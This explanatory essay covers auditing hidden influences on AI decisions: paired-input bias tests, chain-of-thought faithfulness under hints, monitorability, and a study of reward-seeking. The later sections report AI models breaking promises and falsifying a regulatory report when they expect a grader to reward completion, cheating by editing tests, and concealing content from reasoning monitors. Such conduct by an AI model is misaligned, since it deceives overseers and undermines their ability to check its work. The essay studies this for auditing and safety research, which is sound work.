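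These random flips should go equally often in each direction, so the test is still valid, but individual pairs are hard to interpret. In the worked example, suppose that a minority religion never hurts an applicant. Then the 131 flips against the minority are random, and about 131 of the 224 flips in its favour should be random too. Only about 93 would be due to religion, so a pair picked from the 224 as an illustration is more likely than not to be a random flip.

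Both problems have the same remedy, which is to run identical versions against each other as well. Let *p* be the chance that the model approves a particular application with the factor and *q* the chance without it. Two runs that differ in the factor disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and the average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the first expression leaves:

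(p − q)²

Edited pairs disagree more often than identical pairs whenever the factor affects a case, in either direction, so the comparison can reveal an influence even when the flips cancel out exactly. But the extra disagreement is only the square of the factor's effect. A factor that moves every applicant's chances by 10 percentage points adds just one disagreement per 100 pairs, so an auditor would need many runs to detect it. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not make this comparison.

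### Significant effects with intervals that include zero

The published 95% confidence intervals include zero for 17 of the 52 effects. One of these is GPT-4.1's preference for female loan applicants, which is 1.7 points with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. This is odd because all 52 effects had passed a test much stricter than the usual 5% level.

This happens because the intervals ignore the pairing. The researchers calculated them with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is for two separate groups of people and so allows for one group happening to contain better applicants. That can't happen here, because both groups consist of the same applicants. To pass the corrected test, GPT-4.1's effect had to be at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, so its standard error was at most about 0.5 points. An interval that used the pairing would run from about 0.7 to 2.7 at the widest. The intervals that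 include zero are therefore not a strong reason to doubt that these effects exist.

The size of the effects is more doubtful, because estimates that pass a strict test tend to be too large. Arcuschin and colleagues say that readers should treat the effects as lower bounds because their strict tests exclude borderline findings, but this is true of the number of influences, not their size. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of pairs discordant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 points. The average reported effect was 3.4 points, and many effects of that size will pass only when chance has pushed the estimate up.

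In a check described in the paper's appendix, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the pairs for nine hiring factors three times to find out whether the wording of the edits mattered. They ran all of them on Gemma 3 12B with the randomness turned off and without early stopping. The wording made little difference, since the estimates for each factor varied by well under one point on average and never changed direction. But the four factors that the main study had reported as hidden influences had an average effect of 1.6 points in this check, while the five it had not reported, such as willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0. This was only one model, but the result suggests that a factor's absence from the list of findings is weak evidence of how much it matters.

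### Adding a realistic employer

An influence can also appear or disappear when the surrounding text changes. Karvonen and Marks began with a kind of test from earlier research, in which a model instructed not to discriminate screens résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. Four open models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. They then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and scenarios, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

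Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when the researchers added an instruction to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which had been an obvious possible cause.

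A realistic context may reveal a preference the model already had rather than create a new one. Suppose a model scores each résumé, and being Black raises the score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts 98% of white applicants, the racial gap is less than one percentage point, because almost everyone passes. If it accepts half of them, the same preference produces a gap of 8 points, and if it accepts 10%, a gap of 4. The measured gap therefore depends on how near the applicants are to the bar, which is close to Heckman and Siegelman's objection. This effect appeared in the experiment itself, where Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the "top 10%" instruction. That left almost no decisions to compare, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition.

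An auditor who ran only the simple test would have found almost nothing and might have approved a system that treats applicants differently in use. Karvonen and Marks say their own test was also incomplete because it generally lacked detailed job descriptions.

The effects also depend on the language and the task. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on loan applications in English, Arabic and Russian, they found six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. Formal writing made the Gemma models more likely to approve loans but had no clear effect on hiring decisions.

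Artificial cases can also mislead in the other direction, by producing effects that would rarely occur in practice. In the paper's example of ethnicity, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applies for a loan to buy a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 cites possible fraud when the applicant is Caucasian and a strong income when he is African American. But few janitors report such an income, and few people state their ethnicity in a loan application. A model may also respond differently to an artificial case if it detects that the case is a test.

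### What an auditor needs

A paired-input test applies to a system in use only if the auditor runs the same version of the model that makes the real decisions. All seven models in the 2026 study date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors. The auditor also needs the full instructions. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, gaps reached 15 points under some combinations of model, context and anti-discrimination instruction, and the results varied with which of four such instructions they used. The test should also match the real system's answer format, randomness setting, any company documents in the prompt, and cases. Ideally the cases are a sample of past applications, because invented ones may be too strong or too weak for the factor to change the decision.

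A bank or an employer has all of this, but an outsider usually knows at most the model's name. Testing the same model with instructions the outsider has written can show that the model can respond to religion, but not that the bank's system does.

An outsider without the instructions can still send fictitious applications through the employer's website, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements. This tests the whole system as it operates, including any human who reviews the output. But the software may flag two nearly identical applications as duplicates, so the auditor again has to vary the applicants and compare averages. With acceptance rates near 50%, an unpaired study would need about 4,400 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points.

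A person who was refused in March may need to know what the system would have done then if one factor had been different. They can find out only if the company has kept the application, the instructions and the settings, and if the provider still runs the version of the model used in March.

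## When stated reasoning leaves an influence out

A paired-input test can show that an applicant's religion changed some of a model's decisions, but not whether the model's stated reasons cited religion (premise 4) or whether leaving it out misled anyone (premise 5). Psychologists asked both questions about people long before language models existed.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices, and the pair on the far left only 12%. When asked why, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, so they give a plausible cause, usually the one an onlooker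 would have guessed.

### Two generals and one point of law

Judges are trained to give reasons, so they might explain their decisions more accurately than shoppers do. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. A general had supplied another country's army, knowing that it was committing atrocities. The only legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

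Each judge received one of two defendants and one of two precedents at random. According to the experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026), Horvat was a Croat who expressed deep regret and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. Vuković was a Serb who led a nationalist party and told the court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. None of this bears on the legal question. The appendix prints every judge's vote and reasons, and the votes to uphold the conviction were as follows:

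| Defendant | Precedent favours the defence | Precedent favours the prosecution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 |

The choice of defendant changed the rate by 45 percentage points, while the choice of precedent hardly changed it. Yet in their written reasons, 20 of the 32 judges discussed the precedent and none gave the defendant's character as a ground. The judge who came closest upheld Horvat's conviction and referred in passing to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

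The judges may have used the precedent as a means of reaching a result. All five who discussed the prosecution's precedent in Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern resembles how Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one loan application but acceptable in the matched application. Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the results, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. That prediction matched the judges' stated reasons but not their votes, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

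The experiment has some weaknesses. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. With those votes corrected, 9 of 17 judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 14 of 15 upheld Vuković's, a difference of 40 percentage points. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The defendants also differed in nationality, remorse and later career, so the votes don't show which of these mattered. Each judge decided only one version, and some of the 13 who upheld Vuković's conviction would also have upheld Horvat's. For those judges, the written reasons may have been accurate.

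Sympathy may not affect judges' rulings generally. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings. The 2016 experiment is therefore good evidence that judges can omit an influence from their reasons, but weak evidence of how often they do.

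### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. GPT-4o resembled law students in this respect. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and found that they followed the law, unlike the judges, who had followed their sympathies.

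Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, partly by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Those facts did not change its rulings, so the dismissal was accurate. A judge who wrote the same sentence in the 2016 experiment might well have been wrong. A reader could not tell the accurate statement from the inaccurate one, so an auditor has to test premise 3 before counting the wording of the reasons for or against anyone.

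A model that ignores sympathy in one case may still be open to other influences. Posner said more generally in a 2026 lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

### Deciding whether a model cited a factor

A person can read the reasons given by thirty-two judges, but the automated search that Arcuschin and colleagues ran on hiring, loan and admissions decisions produced far too many to read by hand. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether the reasons cited the factor. Under the rule given in the first section, explicitly dismissing the factor counted as citing it, but merely repeating it did not. Paraphrases and implicit references could also count.

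The pipeline applies this check twice. It first drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions. Then, during the paired tests, it calculates the citation rate only over discordant pairs, in which the decision flipped, and drops the factor if that rate exceeds 30%. Restricting the check to flips makes sense, because a model has no reason to cite religion in a decision that religion did not affect. Including the other pairs would push every citation rate towards zero and make almost any influence look hidden.

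Some influences fail the check because the models' stated reasoning mentions them. For example, an applicant's distance from the job affected hiring decisions, but the stated reasoning included it, so premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false.

A factor that passes may still appear in some of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the loan decision flipped. Strictly, an influence is hidden in particular decisions, so a citation rate below 30% means only that it was hidden in most of them.

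Even the 12.4% figure is hard to interpret, because some flips are random. In the breakdown from the previous section, 90 of 1,490 pairs flipped in favour of the minority religion and 35 against it. If a minority religion never hurts an applicant, about 70 of those 125 flips were chance and 55 were due to religion. At a rate of 12.4%, the model would have cited religion in about 16 of the 125. The share of religion-driven flips in which it cited religion could then be anywhere from zero, if all 16 were chance flips, to nearly 30%, if all 16 were among the 55. The published rate can't narrow that range, but repeated runs of each version could.

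### How well the checker reads

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the checker on 100 samples that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels in 84 of them. Since guessing at the same overall rates would have produced about 51 agreements, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.67

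The two humans reached 0.74 with each other, and the best of the eight models tested reached 0.79. The checker made 8 errors in the 79 samples where the humans were confident and 7 errors in the 21 where they were not.

The checker's errors were mostly false alarms. For example, it tended to treat any discussion of an applicant's work history as favouring experience. False alarms matter because the pipeline discards any factor whose measured citation rate exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a checker catches 95% of real citations but also flags 20% of the responses that don't cite the factor. A factor that the model cites 15% of the time will then register at 31%, and the pipeline will discard a hidden influence as an open one. False alarms of this kind caused the pipeline to miss six of the 40 influences that the researchers had planted and told the model to conceal, even though the statistical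 test had detected all six.

The rule about dismissals causes a more serious problem. Grok 4.1 Fast comments on applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. In one test of race, GPT-4.1 mentioned the factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok mentioned it in 67.5%. In loan decisions, Grok often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant to underwriting. The formal definition counts such a remark as citing the factor, but the paper's discussion of limitations treats these cases as errors by the checker. Either way, the pipeline usually drops the factor. For Grok's admissions decisions, it discarded 87% of the candidate factors at the first check and reported no hidden influences.

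Suppose Grok writes that heritage is irrelevant but would have decided the other way if the heritage had been different. Its stated reasoning is then false, which is worse than leaving heritage out, yet the pipeline counts the mention as disclosure. A dismissal does at least show the reader that the model noticed the factor. It would be better to record separately whether the model openly relied on the factor, dismissed it, or left it out. A dismissal combined with a significant effect would then be the most alarming result instead of a reason to drop the factor.

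### Hints that change the answer

Omission is hard to study in loan applications because the influences are small. Researchers have more often used hints, which can change a large share of a model's answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

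*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this method well known. In one version of the experiment, the prompt began with example questions whose correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer and found that only one mentioned the pattern.

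Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Later models trained to reason at length acknowledged influences more often, but still usually left them out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

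Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the experiment on five open models before criticising what others had concluded from it. One of their hints was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another placed the answer in a line of metadata. On 500 science questions, the results were:

| Model | Switched to the professor's answer | Of these, silent about the professor | Switched to the metadata answer | Of these, silent about the metadata |
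|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 292 | 80% | 488 | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 100% | 36 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 179 | 98% | 368 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 174 | 69% | 488 | 97% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 84 | 65% | 156 | 94% |

An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't always misleading. After the metadata hint, Llama 3 8B gave 368 responses that didn't mention the hint, but only 16 of them contained usable reasoning. In the rest, the text before the answer was missing or unintelligible, so it wouldn't mislead a reader about what decided the answer.

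Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. On a larger set of 2,376 questions, Llama 3.2 3B switched to the professor's answer 161 times (7%). If adding any sentence to the prompt changed a fifth of its answers, and the new answers were spread evenly over the three other options, about 7% would match the professor's choice by chance. The model would then be right not to mention the professor. Random changes can't explain Gemma's 488 switches out of 500, but they make a silence rate based on a few dozen switches hard to interpret.

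Zaman and Srivastava's checker, a small open model from OpenAI, was also less accurate than its agreement with human labels on 80 of 100 responses suggests. The reported error rates imply that the humans found the hint cited in only 16 responses, so a checker that always answered "not cited" would have agreed with them on 84. The actual checker caught five of the 16 and wrongly marked nine others as citing the hint. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the overall rates at which responses left out the hint are probably about right, but its label on any particular response is unreliable.

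### Contradictory answers without a known cause

A hint is an artificial influence that the researcher chooses and can look for in the reasoning. In an earlier study led by Arcuschin, *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2025), the researchers looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself. Each answer often came with a coherent argument, and the facts in the two arguments sometimes differed to suit the conclusions.

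The study classed 13% of GPT-4o-mini's question pairs and 7% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's as showing this pattern, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The last two models are the ones that failed to acknowledge most hints, so a model can be almost perfectly consistent on simple comparisons and still leave out what changed its answer on other questions.

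Contradictory answers show that at least one of the two arguments is wrong, but not what produced it. The model may lean towards "yes" when a question is worded in a certain way, or towards whichever item comes first. The test shows that something other than the facts influenced the answers, but an auditor would still need a controlled change to identify that influence, which is F in the five premises.

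### Incomplete or unfaithful

Most of these studies call reasoning "unfaithful" when it omits an influence. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is complete if it mentions every factor that influenced the decision, and faithful if it does not misrepresent what produced the decision. A language model's answer depends on far more internal calculations than a readable paragraph could report, so every explanation omits something, and an omission is not in itself a misrepresentation.

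The distinction is sound. A bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts need not add that it also checked the postcode. The distinction justifies the models' omissions in the hint experiments only if those omissions were also harmless, and the paper offers three pieces of evidence that they often were.

The written reasoning often affects the answer even when it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. On the larger set of science questions, Gemma changed its answer in 531 of the 1,181 cases where it had followed the professor's hint without mentioning it, so the text had affected the answer in those 531 cases. On another dataset, however, it changed none of 83. The test also addresses a narrower question than premise 5 does. It shows that the answer depended on the written argument, but that argument can still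 mislead a reader if the model would have argued the opposite without the hint.

### Asking for more explanations

The paper's second piece of evidence is a measure called *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. The researchers drew 128 responses to each question. If *n* of them switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

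Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that none of the *k* explanations mentions the hint. The value is then averaged over the questions. With the professor hint, Gemma's average came close to 0.9 for 16 explanations, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. They think the model used the hint, but a single short explanation often had no room to mention it.

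But the measure is almost guaranteed to be high even if a model mentions the hint only occasionally. If 10 of 100 explanations mention it, one explanation drawn from them has a 10% chance of mentioning it, while a sample of 16 has an 84% chance of including at least one that does.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the model mentioned hints only occasionally, the curve should rise for every kind of hint, but it stayed nearly flat for the metadata hint. Different base rates could also produce that contrast. On the larger set of questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of its switches and the metadata in 0.4%. If every question had these same rates, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint would be 95% for the professor and only 7% for the metadata. The flat curve shows that the model almost never mentions the metadata, but it doesn't show that the model omits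 the two hints for different reasons.

Lack of room probably doesn't explain these omissions. Yanda Chen's team found that responses that concealed a hint were longer, on average, than those that acknowledged it. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model from the same family. Their pipeline filtered out nearly the same share of factors for both (97.0% and 97.2%) and found the same number of hidden influences.

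The measure is still useful to an auditor, who can ask for 16 explanations of a decision and look for a factor that appears in only one or two. But a refused applicant usually receives one explanation, so the relevant figure for them is faithful@1.

### How much of the hint passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the ways in which a cause can reach its effect. A hint might change the answer directly, leaving the written reasoning as decoration. Or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the reasoning the model wrote in each case. If p(x, c) is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer after reading a question and a piece of reasoning, then:

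direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much adding the hint changes the probability of the hinted answer when the model's original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much the probability changes when the question has no hint but the original reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the model wrote with the hint. For example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability without the hint. Adding only the hint raises this to 30%, and replacing only the reasoning raises it from 10% to 50%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. The two need not add up to the total effect, because the hint and the new reasoning may reinforce each other.

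With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the professor. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma on two. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, as one might expect when the prompt gives the answer away. In Qwen 3 32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so something other than that reasoning caused the switch.

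These results count against the idea that reasoning which omits the hint is always made up after the decision, but they don't show that such reasoning is honest. In one of the paper's examples, a question mentions an electrical path, and the model, given the hint, reinterprets this as a physical path that must be kept clear. That argument may well be how the hint affected the answer, but it is still a bad argument that the model adopted because of the hint.

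An influence can pass through the stated reasons in two ways, and mediation analysis would give a positive indirect effect for both. In the first section's example, a lawyer may affect Judge A's ruling through evidence that the judge cites, and that evidence would have counted for any prisoner who had it. But when religion leads a model to call one applicant's debt ratio insurmountable and another's identical ratio acceptable, the same ratio counts differently for each applicant.

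### Reasoning that leans

Another account is that a hidden factor can influence a model through reasoning that looks sound at every step. As the model writes, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it, and whether to reconsider. The factor may make each choice slightly more likely to go one way without ever being mentioned in the reasoning.

A small bias in each point of a model's reasoning can add up to a much larger bias in its decisions. Suppose a model writes 21 points about a loan application, each with an even chance of favouring approval, and approves if most of them do. It will approve half the time. If something about the applicant raises each point's chance to 55%, the approval rate rises to about 68%. Even a rise to 51%, which no reader could detect in any single sentence, increases approvals by 3.7 percentage points, the size of the religion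 effect in Claude Sonnet 4.

Experiments on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 are consistent with this. Researchers took reasoning that had followed a professor's wrong answer, given as a hint, without mentioning it. They cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model continue from there, with the same question but no hint. The more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model ended at the wrong answer. Support for that answer built up gradually across the text rather than in one decisive sentence. When the researchers showed such reasoning to other models and asked for the flaw, even models that could easily answer the question often agreed with the argument.

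A similar test on résumés showed that bias can enter through remarks that are reasonable to make about an experienced applicant. A candidate's apparent ethnicity and sex changed how often the model said the person was too senior for the job, and whether it went on to say that seniority could be an advantage.

This account also suggests that a model may omit a hint without having learned to hide anything. Training rewards models for correct answers, so their reasoning tends to contain whatever helps to reach one, such as an intermediate result or a recalled fact. Writing "the professor suggested B" seldom helps with the next step. However, training that discourages remarks about race or religion could also cause a model to leave out an influence.

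### When an omission misleads

The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If the written argument determined the decision, it is worth checking, because an applicant who can show that the model miscalculated the debt ratio has a real chance of a different result. If a hidden factor biased the whole argument, the model may respond to a correction by giving another reason for refusing. Checking each step will also find no error when every step is defensible, so the bias can be detected only by comparing the argument with what the model writes about similar applicants.

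On either account, a factor's absence from the stated reasoning is not evidence that it had no effect. If a compliance officer searches a year of loan explanations for the word "religion" and finds no mention of it, the officer has learned almost nothing about whether religion affected the decisions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4 alone, because it also depends on what the stated reasons led the reader to believe. People usually assume that a stated reason would apply to anyone. A refusal that gives a debt ratio of 45% as the reason suggests that other applicants with that ratio will be refused too. If the model would have approved the same application from a member of another religion, that suggestion is false and the omission misleads, even if every sentence in the explanation is true. The explanation would mislead much less if it said the decision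 could have gone either way.

By this standard, when a paired-input test finds a real effect, leaving the influence out of the stated reasoning usually misleads, because both versions contain all the facts the model cites. This also applies to the judges who would have freed Horvat but upheld Vuković's conviction under the same law.

### How much current models reveal

All the models in these hint experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reveal less. Developers read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour as well as bias, so they have begun to track how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability would make the reasoning less informative.

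OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models still had little control over their written reasoning. In November, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) by Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues, examined where this control and the ability to reason silently come from. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently, and some changes in architecture improved silent reasoning too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase its control over its reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

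The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported much the same trend in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected.

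The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result shows that models can conceal content but not how often they do so unprompted.

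These trends change less for loan and hiring decisions than they might seem to, because approving or refusing an application was never hard enough to require written reasoning. Visible reasoning is most informative when a model can't do a task without it, since the model then has to write out the important steps. The commercial models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments favoured Black applicants while answering only yes or no. Newer models can solve much harder problems without written reasoning.

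## When the suspected influence is a belief or a goal

An auditor who suspects that religion affects a model's loan decisions can change the sentence about religion and resubmit the application. But a decision may also depend on a belief or goal that isn't in the application, such as what the model expects its grader to reward, whether it thinks the case is a test, or what it is trying to achieve. To test whether such a belief or goal is an influence, a researcher has to find a way to change it.

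### One act, several goals

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts a list of names. During training, a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs, tests functions like this one. A model that aims to please the user will write a function that works, and so will a model that aims only for a high score. A record of a million such requests would not distinguish the two models, because working code achieves both goals. The models would behave differently only where pleasing the user and scoring well require different code, for example if the grader's tests contained a mistake.

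*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further training. Even a successful measurement therefore does not identify the model's ultimate goal.

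The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model sided with users, apparently out of loyalty, but did so because it reasoned that graders would reward it.

### Teaching a model two conflicting preferences

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that treated a made-up preference as fact. Some documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) more than ordinary loops. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the preference, because a model might imitate the behavior it had read about.

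The researchers first tried teaching one preference at a time, which failed. They had trained a test model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Documents about any other party's preference had much the same effect. An honest, helpful model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

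The solution was to teach two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs that use comprehensions, the measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A model that follows users might write comprehensions 20% of the time in the first condition and 80% in the second, a gap of −60 percentage points. A model that follows the grader just as closely would have a gap of +60. Because the documents say users want the opposite of what the grader wants, a shift towards the grader's preference can no longer plausibly be explained as an attempt to serve users. The researchers usually report the gap in log odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

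A gap of zero is ambiguous, however. It could mean that neither belief matters, or that both matter equally and cancel out.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, though, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and training moved it towards users, but not far enough. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for establishing which party a single model serves.

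### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They tested every pair in both directions on three matters of coding style, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. They then measured the style of the code each copy wrote in 14 kinds of task.

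On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. For each of the three, the estimated probability that its gap with the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions rounds to 100%. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the one between users and European law probably grew too (98%). The trend also varied by task, and in coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

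Nobody is harmed if a model prefers double quotation marks, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model can finish its work only with a restricted tool, and a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The rates of broken promises were:

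| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and made a promise it had already decided to break. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, but the late version also showed by far the larger gap in a second task, which gave it an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

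The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap comes from the drop to 9% when it read that the grader rewards honesty. The gap is still strong evidence of an influence, but it shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, not that the documents had made it more dishonest.

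Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the other three parties, was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. This check is more independent than the first because Højmark and colleagues had not built these models themselves.

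### What else the documents may have changed

Unlike a paired-input test, which changes a sentence, this experiment changes the model, so the fine-tuned copy may differ from the original in more than one belief. The early version of o3, for example, broke its promise less often than before in both conditions, probably because so many documents about honesty had made honesty more prominent. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on similar documents removes any change that both share, but not a change that affects only one of them. The researchers did not compare the copies with the original on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

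A more serious possibility is that later versions were simply better at using what they had read. Suppose the early version already leaned slightly towards the grader but rarely recalled the documents while coding. If a later version had the same leaning but recalled them more often, its grader gaps would grow while gaps that started near zero would stay there, which resembles the reported pattern.

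Later versions mentioned the taught preferences more often. Among the longest responses in the ten tasks the researchers checked for this, the rate rose from about 1% to 11%. When they kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average grader gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's responses in each of those ten tasks, and none in several, so the comparison rests on a small and unusual sample.

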